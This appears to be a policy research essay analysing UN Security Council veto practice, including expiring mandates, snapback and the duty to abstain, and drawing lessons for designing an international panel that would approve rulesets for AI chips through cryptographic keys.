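Deadlock can also hold up routine administration. Members choose the heads of all the sanctions committees and working groups as a single package. China and Russia do not recognise the revived committee on Iran, so in August 2026 none of these bodies had a chair for the year, including those on countries uninvolved in the dispute.

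So the Council as a whole is not paralysed, although it comes close on some of the worst wars. Some of its failures also have causes other than the veto. CIVICUS Lens lists Afghanistan among the crises where vetoes block action, but no permanent member has vetoed a draft resolution on Afghanistan since the Soviet Union did in January 1980. In 2023 the Council unanimously condemned the Taliban's ban on Afghan women working for the UN. The Taliban ignored the condemnation, and the Council has imposed no new sanctions in response.

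### Would the Council have acted without the veto?

On one view, a veto mostly makes an existing disagreement visible. Removing the veto would not make the permanent members agree about a war. China and Russia would still have opposed force in the strait, and the United States would still have armed Israel. Other states would have had to carry out a resolution over these members' opposition, and the members could have made that difficult.

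The fate of the resolutions that did pass supports this. Iran kept attacking ships after the resolution of March 2026, and neither side in Gaza obeyed the Ramadan ceasefire. The Council authorised a force for Rwanda, but hardly any countries sent troops.

The political scientist Erik Voeten made a related argument in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001). He modelled the Council as a negotiation in which a superpower can act without permission, alone or with allies. Other permanent members may then accept a resolution they dislike to gain some influence over action that would otherwise happen without them. If he is right, the Council's activity depends heavily on what its strongest member could do by itself, and counting vetoes reveals little about this.

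But the argument from disagreement is weaker when a resolution needs little help to take effect. Referring Syria to the International Criminal Court needed nine votes and no veto. Sending aid across a particular border needed the Council's permission and ready drivers. In these cases most members wanted to act and had the means, but one or two states stopped them, so the veto caused the inaction in any ordinary sense.

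Defenders also say that the threat of a veto makes sponsors compromise. It clearly makes them rewrite their drafts, but weakening a draft is a compromise only if the sponsors get something in return. On Syria, the other members accepted narrower aid resolutions that kept at least one crossing open. Bahrain gave up nearly everything in its Hormuz draft, and China and Russia still vetoed it. They had no reason to reward the concessions because they were no worse off if the draft failed.

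Connally argued in the 1940s that the veto helps keep the great powers from fighting each other, which is hard to check against the record. The Korean War comes closest to a test. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council and so did not veto its recommendation of military help for South Korea. By November American soldiers under the UN flag were fighting Chinese soldiers.

The United States would very likely have defended South Korea anyway, so even this case is weak evidence. Nuclear weapons have also given the permanent members a much stronger reason than the veto to avoid war with each other. And the veto cannot stop a state that acts without asking permission, as the attack on Iran showed. It probably still helps a little, by letting a great power defeat a hostile resolution without resisting it by force.

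### What this predicts for a key panel

Much of the Council's work concerns countries where no permanent member has a vital interest, which helps explain why most drafts pass. A panel holding AI compute keys would handle few such cases. The United States and China have the leading AI companies, their armed forces want the technology, and any limit on the largest training runs would fall mainly on them. The Council's overall success rate is therefore too optimistic a guide. Its record on Syria and Gaza is a better one, and it suggests that a panel that had to agree on new restrictions would often deadlock over the most capable systems.

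Even the overall rate of agreement is not very encouraging for a panel that needs every signature. In 2025 the Security Council adopted 44 resolutions, 27 of them unanimously, so all five permanent members voted for at least 61%. Five states that each agreed nine times in ten, independently of one another, would all agree about as often (59%).

A vote in April 2024 is a closer parallel to the decisions a key panel would face than any of the wars. The United States and Japan proposed a resolution reaffirming the existing treaty ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and urging states not to develop such weapons. It would have applied to every state, but the United States had recently accused Russia of developing such a weapon. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, although Russia was already bound by the treaty. A proposal to cap AI training could fail the same way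 if one country was about to exceed the cap.

The main reason for optimism is that an AI catastrophe could harm the state that cast the veto. Russia did not have to live with the consequences of its vetoes on Syria, and the United States was in no danger from the war in Gaza. If a government believed that a training run might produce a system nobody could control, it would have a selfish reason to help stop the run, even if one of its own companies was responsible. But that incentive depends on the government's belief, and governments that disagree about the size of the danger will also disagree about whether stopping is in their interest.

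In 2004 the Council unanimously required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A key panel might likewise agree most easily, and fairly quickly, on rules to keep the most dangerous AI systems away from criminals, because all its members would gain without having to restrain themselves.

Agreement among the permanent members can also break down over time. Between 2006 and 2017 the Council unanimously adopted several rounds of sanctions over North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, China and Russia vetoed the next round. North Korea's weapons had become more dangerous in the meantime, but relations among the permanent members had collapsed. States might likewise set up a key panel while they are all alarmed and find a decade later that they can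 no longer agree on how to use it.

A narrower agenda would help somewhat. A panel that dealt only with chips would have no committee on Iran to hold up its other work, and it could approve each ruleset separately instead of in packages. But its members would have less to trade. On the Council, a state can give way on one country in return for support on another. Members of a key panel would have to look for such bargains outside the panel, and a state that withheld its signature over a training limit might really want a concession on Taiwan or export controls.

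Because a signed ruleset would take effect by itself, a missing signature would nearly always matter, as the veto did over the International Criminal Court. If the locks held, even the strongest state could not go ahead without the panel, which would remove the pressure that, in Voeten's account, persuades reluctant members to settle.

Pocket vetoes would be as hard to see as they are in the Security Council. A log of signatures would show who refused a ruleset, but not which rulesets were never proposed because the United States or China was sure to refuse. The panel could require its technical staff to publish every safety rule they recommended and submit it for signature. Any state blocking a rule would then at least have to do so openly.

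## When agreement fails: expiring mandates and expiring chip licences

When the members of the Security Council can't agree, their last decision stays in force until its end date, if it has one. A permanent member can therefore end a UN mission it dislikes by vetoing the renewal. If a measure has no end date, a permanent member that likes it can keep it in force by vetoing its repeal. Designers of a key panel must likewise decide what the chips do when states fail to agree on new rules.

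### The end of the Western Sahara mission

The UN mission in Western Sahara lapsed on 31 October 2026, although the American draft resolution would have extended it by six months and the Russian draft by a year. At least twelve of the fifteen Security Council members voted for one draft or the other.

The UN had authorised 534 personnel for its Western Sahara mission and budgeted more than $62 million for the final year. *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the UN began sending home about 160 military observers, cutting 180 civilian and affiliated posts, and closing about 13 sites.

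The lapse suited Morocco much better than the Polisario Front. Morocco's royal palace welcomed it and called the mission an "instrument to internationalize the dispute", according to ABC News' *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026). The Polisario Front had thanked Russia for its veto on the Friday, as Lederer reports, but by Sunday it was calling the end of the mission unacceptable. The United States backs Morocco, so it probably had less to fear from two failed votes than Russia did. When a mandate is about to expire, the side that can accept losing it has more bargaining power.

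Fighting could now get worse, although Morocco has promised to keep observing the ceasefire (Eljechtimi, 2026, *Morocco says it will uphold Western Sahara ceasefire after UN mission ends*). On 10 November the Polisario's leader declared a general mobilisation, and on the same day a drone, reportedly Moroccan, hit a Mauritanian vehicle in the buffer zone and killed one person. In an analysis published by allAfrica (2026), the Institute for Security Studies warns that without observers such incidents could multiply and draw in Algeria and Mauritania. But the Polisario abandoned the ceasefire in 2020 while the observers were still there, and two of the three armed incidents the analysis lists for 2026 happened before the observers left. Five weeks is too short to tell how much difference the mission made.

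### Sanctions without monitors

Parts of a sanctions regime can expire while the rest stays in force. The Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia vetoed. The panel closed at the end of April. According to Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, the panel's last report had described Russia's own breaches of the sanctions.

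Russia could not lift the sanctions themselves, because Britain, France or the United States would have vetoed that. Before the vote, it had also asked for the sanctions to expire each year unless renewed. If the other members had agreed, Russia could have ended the sanctions a year later by vetoing their renewal.

The Iran panel that Russia and China ended by veto in September 2026 had never done any work. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General had proposed members a year earlier, but appointments need the consent of all fifteen Council members, and they never agreed. The sanctions still freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026), but the Council has no independent experts to report who is breaking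 them.

A key panel could end up in the same position if its rulesets lasted indefinitely while its inspectors needed a fresh mandate every year. If that mandate lapsed, the chips would keep enforcing the rules, but nobody would be looking for secret data centres or broken locks. Aarne and Petrie think some inspections would be necessary even with good locks, since nobody could fully trust unsupervised enclosures to resist attack.

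### Aid to Syria, six months at a time

By 2022, Russia's vetoes had left the UN with one authorised crossing for aid into north-western Syria, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border. About four million people in the area needed help. The authorisation was due to expire on 10 July.

Ireland and Norway proposed extending the crossing's mandate for six months, and then for another six unless the Council decided otherwise. Russia wanted six months, with a new vote required for any further extension. The main difference was what would happen if the Council deadlocked in January. The crossing would have stayed open under the Irish and Norwegian draft and closed under Russia's.

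On 8 July thirteen members supported the Irish and Norwegian draft, but Russia vetoed it. Russia's own draft got two votes. The authorisation lapsed for two days, and then the Council adopted a six-month renewal on Russia's terms, with Britain, France and the United States abstaining. The next renewal, in January 2023, was unanimous.

The bargaining failed in July 2023. Russia vetoed a nine-month extension that had thirteen votes in favour, and its own six-month draft again got two votes. Syria's government then offered to let the UN use the Bab al-Hawa crossing, but on conditions that the UN at first found unacceptable, and UN convoys did not return there until 19 September. Some aid still got through two other crossings, which the government had opened after the earthquake that February. The lapse made aid depend on the government's consent, which Russia had wanted all along but had been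 unable to win in a vote.

Shorter mandates gave Russia more chances to bargain. A chip ruleset that expired every three months would give a reluctant state four chances a year, twice as many as Russia had over Bab al-Hawa.

### Iraq and the reverse veto

On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. The resolution had no end date. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait the following February, but the Council kept the embargo to make Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. The ban on Iraqi exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

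Either Britain or the United States could veto that finding, a power the legal scholar David Caron called a "reverse veto" in 1993. By the mid-1990s China, France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions, but President Clinton said in 1997 that they would last "until the end of time or as long as he [Saddam Hussein] lasts". A reverse veto rarely shows up in the voting record, because supporters of a measure with no end date don't need to call a vote, and its opponents have little reason to call one they will lose.

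The main relief from the embargo did have an end date. From December 1996 Iraq could sell oil under UN supervision to buy food and medicine, but the Council had to renew the arrangement roughly every six months. If the members had deadlocked, the relief would have ended and the embargo would have continued. The Council finally lifted the trade embargo in May 2003, after the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq and overthrown Saddam.

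In 2000 the Council began putting end dates on new sanctions, starting with a one-year arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea. A permanent member could no longer keep such sanctions in place indefinitely by vetoing their removal (the "reverse veto"), but it could end them by vetoing their renewal. Russia ended the sanctions on Mali this way in August 2023, although thirteen members voted to renew them.

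### Snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran needed a default outcome that neither side could exploit too easily. Iran would limit its nuclear programme, and the Council would lift its sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect, dealt with this by reversing the question the Council would vote on:

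1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council that it believes Iran is seriously failing to keep its commitments. It needs nobody else's agreement.
2. The Council then has thirty days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the resolution passes, Iran keeps its relief. Any permanent member can veto it.
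4. If no such resolution passes within the thirty days, the old sanctions return automatically.

The clause kept the veto but changed which side benefited from it. Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, because no resolution was needed to bring them back. A Western veto could stop the Council from continuing the relief.

The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Almost all the other Council members replied that a state outside the deal could not trigger it, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

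Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal when they triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. They had to act soon because the clause would expire on 18 October. A state that can bring about a default outcome can also demand concessions for delaying it, and the three offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran gave inspectors access again, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

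On 19 September the Council rejected the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. Before the vote, France argued that Iran held far more enriched uranium than the deal allowed, according to UN News' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months and lost by the same margin. Neither draft came close to the nine votes it needed, so the Western members did not need their vetoes. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, the evening of 27 September in New York.

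Russia and China rejected this, arguing that the notification was invalid because the three European states had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and broken their commitments. In their view, all of Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and Iran's nuclear programme left the Council's agenda. The Europeans and their allies reply that only the parts suspending the sanctions have ended, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Britain told a United Nations meeting that six earlier resolutions are back in force, according to the transcript.

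The dispute has spread to the Council's routine business. *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Russia's ambassador criticised the Council's president for holding a meeting on what he called a "non-existent agenda item". In another United Nations transcript, Russia says that it and China blocked the Council's March 2026 programme of work for the same reason. Snapback kept Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions, but it could not make them enforce the sanctions or stop them from blocking the monitors.

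A chip could carry out a snapback more reliably. Suppose three states agree to loosen a ruleset, on condition that any of them can later object. Thirty days after a validly signed objection, the chips would return to the stricter rules unless all three states signed to keep the looser ones. No state could ignore the change, the way Russia and China have ignored the return of UN sanctions on Iran. But an objection made in bad faith would work too, because the chips could check who had signed it but not whether the complaint was true. An owner could also stop the objection from reaching its chips. Making the looser rules expire by default would prevent this, but it would also let any state end them by not signing a renewal.

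### Chip rules with an end date

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each update to a chip's ruleset has a lifetime, for example three months. A clock inside the device tracks this time, and the device locks if its owner has not installed a new update before it runs out. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among their design requirements. An owner who could slow the clock could delay the lock.

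The limited lifetime is meant to make owners adopt new rules. The first versions might last only a month, so that the panel could fix bugs quickly. Lifetimes could get longer once the software was stable, but they might have to shrink again if AI changed so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

Owners could instead prove which version they were running, and other states could retaliate against anyone who fell behind. This avoids automatic lockdowns but has loopholes. If devices allowed owners to return to an earlier version, an owner could install the new rules, prove this, and then secretly restore the old ones. If devices did not allow this, a state could delay its update until everyone else had updated, and for a while only its chips would be free of the new restriction.

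The danger of giving rulesets a limited lifetime is that the approvers fail to agree on the next update and every device locks. The Council sometimes gives itself more time with a "technical rollover", a short extension of a mandate on unchanged terms, but a permanent member can veto that too. Aarne and Petrie suggest making it easier to extend the old ruleset than to approve a new one. A new ruleset would still need every approver's signature, but an extension would need fewer.

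### One refusal among three approvers

Suppose approvers A, B and C have a ruleset that expires on 31 March. Running all the AI chips is worth $1 billion a week to A, $10 billion to B and $6 billion to C. One-fifth of each sum comes from developing new frontier models and the rest from using existing ones. A refuses to renew the rules unless the others give it something in return. (The figures are invented.)

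If all three must sign, every chip locks on 1 April. B and C together lose $16 billion a week, while A loses $1 billion. A simple bargaining model assumes that the parties share the gains from agreement equally. The gains are $17 billion a week, or about $5.7 billion each. A gets $1 billion of its share from its own chips, so B and C would have to give it concessions worth the remaining $4.7 billion.

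| Arrangement | What A's refusal stops | Weekly loss to B and C | Weekly concessions to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must sign an extension | All chips | $16 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Any two can sign | Nothing | None | None |
| Any one can sign | Nothing | None | None |
| All three must sign, with a baseline ruleset | Frontier development | $3.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Rules never expire and can only loosen | Any loosening | None from current uses | None for current uses |

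In this model, a state gains by refusing only if its chips provide less than a third of the total value. C's chips provide slightly more than a third, so C would gain nothing by refusing. The states with the fewest chips gain the most from a unanimity rule. Real states might hold out for much more or less than an equal share. A government that faced an election, or whose hospitals depended on AI, would be under pressure to settle quickly.

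When any two approvers can extend the rules, A has no leverage on its own, but it can team up with C. If both refuse to extend them, B loses $10 billion a week and A and C together lose $7 billion. Splitting that $17 billion equally between the two sides would give each $8.5 billion, so B would owe A and C concessions worth $1.5 billion a week. The same threat would not work against A or C, because the two states making it would lose more than the state they were threatening. With three approvers, a majority rule therefore protects every state except one whose chips provide more than half of the value. That state would probably be the leading AI state, whose consent the panel would need most.

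If any one approver can extend the rules, nobody can be cut off unless all three refuse. But suppose researchers discover a new danger, and B and C want a stricter ruleset. A can refuse to sign it and keep extending the old one, so the permissive rules last as long as A likes. The same kind of reverse veto kept the Iraq embargo in place, but here it prevents tighter restrictions.

Under the two-signature rule, B and C could let the old rules expire, leaving A to choose between stricter rules and locked chips. Aarne and Petrie mention this as a possible advantage of letting a group block the system. The group could use its leverage to demand more safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits. It could also demand something unrelated to AI, and the chips would still lock if A refused.

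Easy extensions also let a state evade rules it has agreed to. Suppose all three states sign a stricter ruleset, but A secretly signs an extension of the old one and sends it only to some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed, so they would keep running under the old one. Under the two-signature rule, A would need an accomplice to sign the extension too.

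Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical defences. Chips could report which ruleset they were running, but a government could pretend that some chips were missing. Or each state's key could sit inside a tamper-proof device that numbered every signature and refused to sign two rulesets for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of such a device to further research.

A refusal to renew the chip licences would be most dangerous if it came from a state that had already bypassed the locks on its own chips, since those chips would keep working when everyone else's stopped.

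### A baseline ruleset

When its rules expire, a chip could fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of stopping completely. This ruleset would permit a restricted set of computations despite any refusal to renew the expired rules. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights.

They describe two kinds of computation that the exemption might protect. One is anything that runs on a small enough cluster with a slow enough connection to other machines. The limit could match the computing power that criminals could get from consumer chips anyway, so the exemption would add little danger. The other is work that the authorities have already approved, such as running a model that tests have shown to be safe. The authorities could never withdraw that approval.

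In the example, if a baseline ruleset protected all existing uses, A could demand concessions worth $0.9 billion a week instead of $4.7 billion. Extensions might then be unnecessary, because letting a ruleset expire would no longer be catastrophic. States might also be more willing to accept a panel that could outvote them, since the worst outcome would be running their chips on the baseline. Aarne and Petrie still doubt that a major state would accept a permanent ban on its frontier research.

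A baseline ruleset would be very hard to build into the first generation of devices. The chip would have to recognise permitted work on its own after the panel had stopped issuing instructions. Petrie and colleagues call their descriptions of such mechanisms rough sketches and are not confident that every mechanism would work or be desirable.

A drawback of irrevocable approval is that the panel could not ban an approved model if someone found a way to make it help with a cyberattack. The panel could offer a corrected version, but an attacker would keep using the old one.

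### Rules that can only loosen

Another option is a ratchet, under which new rules can permit more than the old ones but never less. Aarne and Petrie point out that designers could do this with rulesets that never expire and updates that owners can ignore. An owner would then install only updates that allowed its chips to do something new.

Nobody could use a ratchet to extract concessions by threatening a rival's existing chips, because there would be nothing to renew. But the panel could not add restrictions in response to new evidence, or even force owners to fix a bug that allowed forbidden work.

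The starting rules would therefore have to be strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a serious AI incident that convinces governments the danger is real but leaves them unsure how far it extends. New chips might then block all computations above a moderate size, and the panel would add exceptions as it learned which kinds of work were safe. These chips would go first to data centres that ran only approved models. Frontier research would stop for a while, then gradually move to the new chips.

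Most of the world's chips would have no such locks when the scheme began. The size limit would also weaken as algorithms improved, because developers would need less computation to reach a given capability. A training run small enough to be legal could eventually produce a dangerous model, and the panel could not lower the limit on chips already in use.

Like the Iraq embargo, a ratchet gives most power to whoever wants the restrictions to continue. If loosening any rule requires three signatures, one state can keep the starting rules in place indefinitely. It might do this because it is more worried about AI than the others, or because it is behind and wants its rivals to stop advancing. In the second case, it could trade its signature for concessions, though it would be offering new freedoms rather than threatening to remove existing ones.

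### The case for a veto over AI development

Aarne and Petrie also consider deliberately keeping a state's power to stop every chip, which has so far looked like a flaw. Advanced AI could harm all of humanity, so perhaps nobody should develop it without the consent of all the major parties. On this view, development should stop if the approvers can't agree that the next generation of models is acceptable. A company that builds such a model would expose people in other countries to some of the risk, so their governments ought to be able to refuse.

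The case for stopping by default is strong when a mistake would be irreversible. Developers can train a model a year later if caution proves unnecessary, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. A panel that stopped by default would also avoid the Council's problem with Syria, where the killing continued while members argued about what to do.

Delay can also harm people if the next model would have helped doctors find treatments or engineers find flaws in software. The veto works as a form of consent only if states use it to express a judgement about risk. A government bargaining over something else could claim it refused out of concern for safety, and others would struggle to prove otherwise, because experts disagree about the risks in good faith.

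The argument also supports many more vetoes than any of the designs offer. People in Brazil and Nigeria would bear the risk of a global catastrophe as much as people in China and the United States. If bearing the risk entitles a country to a veto, nearly two hundred countries should have one, and development would probably never resume. If only three major powers get one, it is because of their chips, armies or bargaining strength, much as the permanent members got theirs because of their position in 1945. A veto for a few powerful states might still be better than requiring no consent, but it would not give everyone at risk a say.

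### Separating research from hospitals and power grids

A veto over AI development would be much easier to defend if it left existing services alone. A hospital using AI to read scans, or a grid operator using it to balance supply and demand, should not have to stop because two governments are arguing about a training run. Aarne and Petrie suggest applying the panel's rulesets and vetoes to research chips. Chips that run existing models, especially in critical systems, would instead follow a baseline ruleset that prevents research.

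Training a model and running one are hard to tell apart from inside a chip. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt large numbers of problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Much of this computation consists of running a model, which is also what a hospital's chips do. Limits on cluster size would not fully solve the problem, because the largest models need many connected chips just to answer questions. A list of approved models would be safer, but while the panel was deadlocked, the hospital could be stuck with an old model and any security flaws in it.

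Some warning before a lockdown would help owners whose chips were misclassified. When the Western Sahara mandate lapsed, the UN kept a smaller team to withdraw people and equipment in an orderly way. A chip with an expired ruleset has no similar transition period unless its designers build one in, for example by letting it run at reduced capacity for a few weeks. That would give a hospital time to prove that its chips were in the wrong category, but a laboratory could use the same weeks to finish a training run.

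Protecting hospitals and power grids would also make refusal easier. A government that shut down every hospital's AI would face immediate anger at home and abroad, which would push it towards a settlement. If its refusal stopped only research, most people would notice nothing for months. A pause that began as a bargaining tactic could then last for years, particularly if the refusing state had little frontier research of its own.

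## How veto holders exempt themselves and their allies

A permanent member can use its veto even when the Council is discussing that member's own behaviour. The UN Charter's one safeguard against this is in Article 27(3), which creates the veto but also says that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" on certain decisions about settling it. Permanent members have ignored this duty for most of the Council's history. They have also used the veto to protect their allies, which the Charter does not forbid. States holding compute keys would face a similar temptation because they would be approving rules for their own chips.

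### The duty to abstain

A Council member that is party to a dispute, whether elected or permanent, must abstain from voting only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter and Article 52(3), which covers regional settlements. Under Chapter VI the Council can investigate a dispute and recommend how to settle it. Sanctions and military force come under Chapter VII, where a permanent member may veto action against itself even if it started the war.

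Wouters and Ruys (2005), in *Security Council Reform*, describe this as a compromise between the principle that nobody should judge their own case and the principle that the Council should never coerce a permanent member. The compromise stops well short of Evatt's 1945 proposal to keep the veto out of peaceful settlement altogether.

In the early years, members mostly followed the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting on it. In February 1946 the Council discussed the British and French troops still in Syria and Lebanon. Britain and France denied that there was a dispute in the legal sense but did not vote, and France said it had meant to set an example. Britain abstained again in 1947 on its complaint against Albania over mines that had killed 44 British sailors in the Corfu Channel. India and Pakistan each abstained on the conflict between them while serving on the Council.

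Milano (2015), in *Russia's veto in the Security Council*, counts eight cases in which members complied with the abstention rule between 1946 and 1951, then sixteen in which they did not between 1952 and 1990. Counts vary slightly, and a 2014 list by Security Council Report also includes Argentina, which stayed out of a June 1960 vote on Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. No member has expressly abstained under the rule since.

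A French veto in 1976 shows how the abstention rule weakened. The newly independent Comoros claimed the island of Mayotte, which France had kept. When France vetoed a draft resolution on the dispute, Benin, Libya, Panama and Tanzania asked whether it was allowed to vote. The French representative replied that he could give "a rather impressive list of precedents" in which members had done the same and nobody had objected. This was a weak legal argument, but the veto stood and became another precedent for later states to cite.

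### Parties, disputes and situations

A state can usually find a reason why the duty to abstain does not apply to it. For example, it can deny that it is a "party" to the dispute. Members have argued over whether a state becomes a party by giving one side substantial military and diplomatic support. Wouters and Ruys say lawyers read "party" more narrowly than "interested state", so arming a combatant is probably not enough. A broader reading might require Britain, France and the United States to abstain along with Russia on Ukraine, and a draft resolution would then need nine votes from the other eleven members.

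A state can also say that the Council is dealing with a "situation" and not a "dispute". Roughly, a situation is what is happening on the ground, while a dispute consists of the claims that governments make against each other. Most wars involve both, and Council members have avoided the word "dispute" to keep their votes. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, replies that a situation is broad enough to exist alongside a dispute, so the label does not remove the duty to abstain. This seems right, because otherwise any member could escape the rule by calling a dispute a situation.

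Finally, a state can claim that a draft falls under Chapter VII. Drafts under Chapter VII usually say so, but those under Chapter VI rarely name their chapter. Diplomats sometimes leave the chapter unclear on purpose because this helps them agree on a text.

The Charter doesn't say who settles these arguments. In a comment on Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008), written during Russia's war with Georgia, the legal scholar Andreas Paulus says that the Council itself decides whether the duty to abstain applies, and that in UN practice the veto covers that decision too. A permanent member could therefore veto a finding that it must abstain. The Council's president can sometimes avoid this by declaring the answer obvious, but since the early 1960s the members have informally agreed not to let the question come up.

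### Vetoes in a state's own cause

In October 1956 Israel invaded Egypt under a secret plan with Britain and France, which wanted to take back control of the Suez Canal. On 30 October Britain and France vetoed an American draft resolution that called on Israel to withdraw and on other states not to use force. They vetoed a similar Soviet draft the same day, and began bombing Egypt the next. On 4 November the Soviet Union vetoed a draft on its own invasion of Hungary. In less than a week, three of the five permanent members had blocked the Council from acting on wars they were fighting or about to join.

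According to Wouters and Ruys, the duty to abstain did not apply to the Soviet vetoes on Hungary and, in 1980, Afghanistan, or to the American vetoes on Grenada and Nicaragua in the 1980s. The duty may not apply, for example, when the Council handles an invasion under Chapter VII, so the rule can fail to cover the gravest cases even when every state obeys it.

In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting the Contra rebels and mining Nicaragua's harbours. Under the Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, but in July and October the United States vetoed draft resolutions calling for compliance.

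In December 1989 American troops invaded Panama and overthrew its ruler, Manuel Noriega. The United States vetoed a draft resolution censuring the invasion, and Britain and France also voted against it. In January 1990 the United States vetoed another draft, about its soldiers' entry into the Nicaraguan ambassador's residence in Panama City. The legal scholar Yehuda Blum, cited by Wouters and Ruys, lists both among eighteen cases in which a Council member voted although the duty to abstain seemed to apply. Eight of the eighteen involved vetoes, of which four were American, three Soviet and one French.

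The United States once used a veto to obtain a formal exemption. In mid-2002 the International Criminal Court was about to open, and the American government did not want it to try American peacekeepers. On 30 June the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia. Within two weeks the Council unanimously asked the court to refrain for a year from pursuing peacekeepers from countries that had not joined it. The request applied on paper to all such countries and did not mention the United States.

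### Ukraine

Russia has blocked four draft resolutions and two amendments on Ukraine. After its troops seized Crimea in 2014, it organised a referendum there on joining Russia. On 15 March thirteen Council members voted for a draft declaring the referendum invalid, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Russia annexed Crimea within days. Malenovsky (2015) argues that the draft fell under Chapter VI and that Russia, as a party to the dispute, had no right to vote. No Council member said so at the time. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own votes in future disputes.

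In July 2015 Russia vetoed a draft resolution to create an international tribunal for those who had shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The draft invoked Chapter VII, so the duty of parties to a dispute to abstain did not apply. A Dutch court later convicted three men in their absence.

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven members voted for a draft resolution deploring its aggression. Russia vetoed it. Trahan says in *Remarks by Professor Jennifer Trahan* that this draft too arguably fell under Chapter VI, in which case the veto should not have counted. In September Russia vetoed a draft condemning the referendums it had organised in four occupied regions.

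In February 2025, Russia used its veto more subtly, in effect editing a resolution about a war it was fighting. The United States had proposed a short text calling for a swift end to the war in Ukraine. European members wanted to add that Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity should be respected, and that the peace should be just, lasting and in line with the UN Charter. Russia vetoed both additions and then voted for the American text, which passed.

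If Russia had abstained in March 2014 and on both 2022 drafts, all three would have passed, but they are unlikely to have stopped the war. A Chapter VI resolution could have condemned the invasion but not imposed sanctions, and the General Assembly adopted similar condemnations anyway. Russia would mainly have lost the ability to say that the Council had never ruled against it.

### Attempts to revive the rule

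The invasion revived interest in the abstention rule. Norway, then on the Council, said on the day of the first 2022 veto that Russia should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter". Ecuador and Sierra Leone later made similar complaints while serving on the Council. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on international cooperation that calls for full adherence to Article 27(3). Nine speakers from outside the Council, two of them on behalf of larger groups, demanded the same at a Council debate in November 2025. None of the Council's fifteen members joined them.

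In 2014, Security Council Report thought the duty had disappeared "under a tacit agreement". Kato finds no such agreement and concludes that members are still legally bound. His argument is stronger, especially since the General Assembly adopted the Pact without a vote. But a duty can remain legally binding and have almost no effect on how states behave.

Supporters have proposed several ways to revive the duty of parties to a dispute to abstain from voting. Milano proposes that the Council formally announce its return. Sponsors could state in their draft resolutions that they are acting under Chapter VI, which would remove one excuse for not abstaining. *Das Veto in eigener Sache*, a German law article, proposes that the General Assembly request an advisory opinion. It argues that the duty follows from both Article 27(3) and the principle of good faith, but describes the legal consequences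 of a breach as unclear.

Enforcing the duty to abstain is probably the hardest problem. If the International Court of Justice agreed that Russia must abstain and Russia voted no anyway, somebody would have to declare that the vote did not count, and the other permanent members would know that the same ruling could be used against them.

### Protecting allies

The duty to abstain does not cover a partner of one of the parties, and in recent decades permanent members have used most of their vetoes on behalf of partners. The table below sorts the vetoes since 2000, with some judgement, using Sievers and Daws's list of subjects and adding the vetoes of 2026. "Own conduct" includes Russia's vetoes on Ukraine, on UN observers in Georgia after the 2008 war, and on weapons in space, as well as the American veto on Bosnia. "Partners" are Israel for the United States, and Syria, Iran, North Korea,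 Myanmar, Venezuela and Zimbabwe for China and Russia.

| State | Vetoes since 2000 | Own conduct | Protecting a partner | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 42 | 8 | 26 | 8 |
| United States | 22 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| China | 18 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| Total | 82 | 9 | 62 | 11 |

About three-quarters of the vetoes protected a partner. Some of these could instead be counted as protecting the veto holder itself. For example, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Aleppo while its own aircraft were bombing the city. Reclassifying a few vetoes would not change the proportions much.

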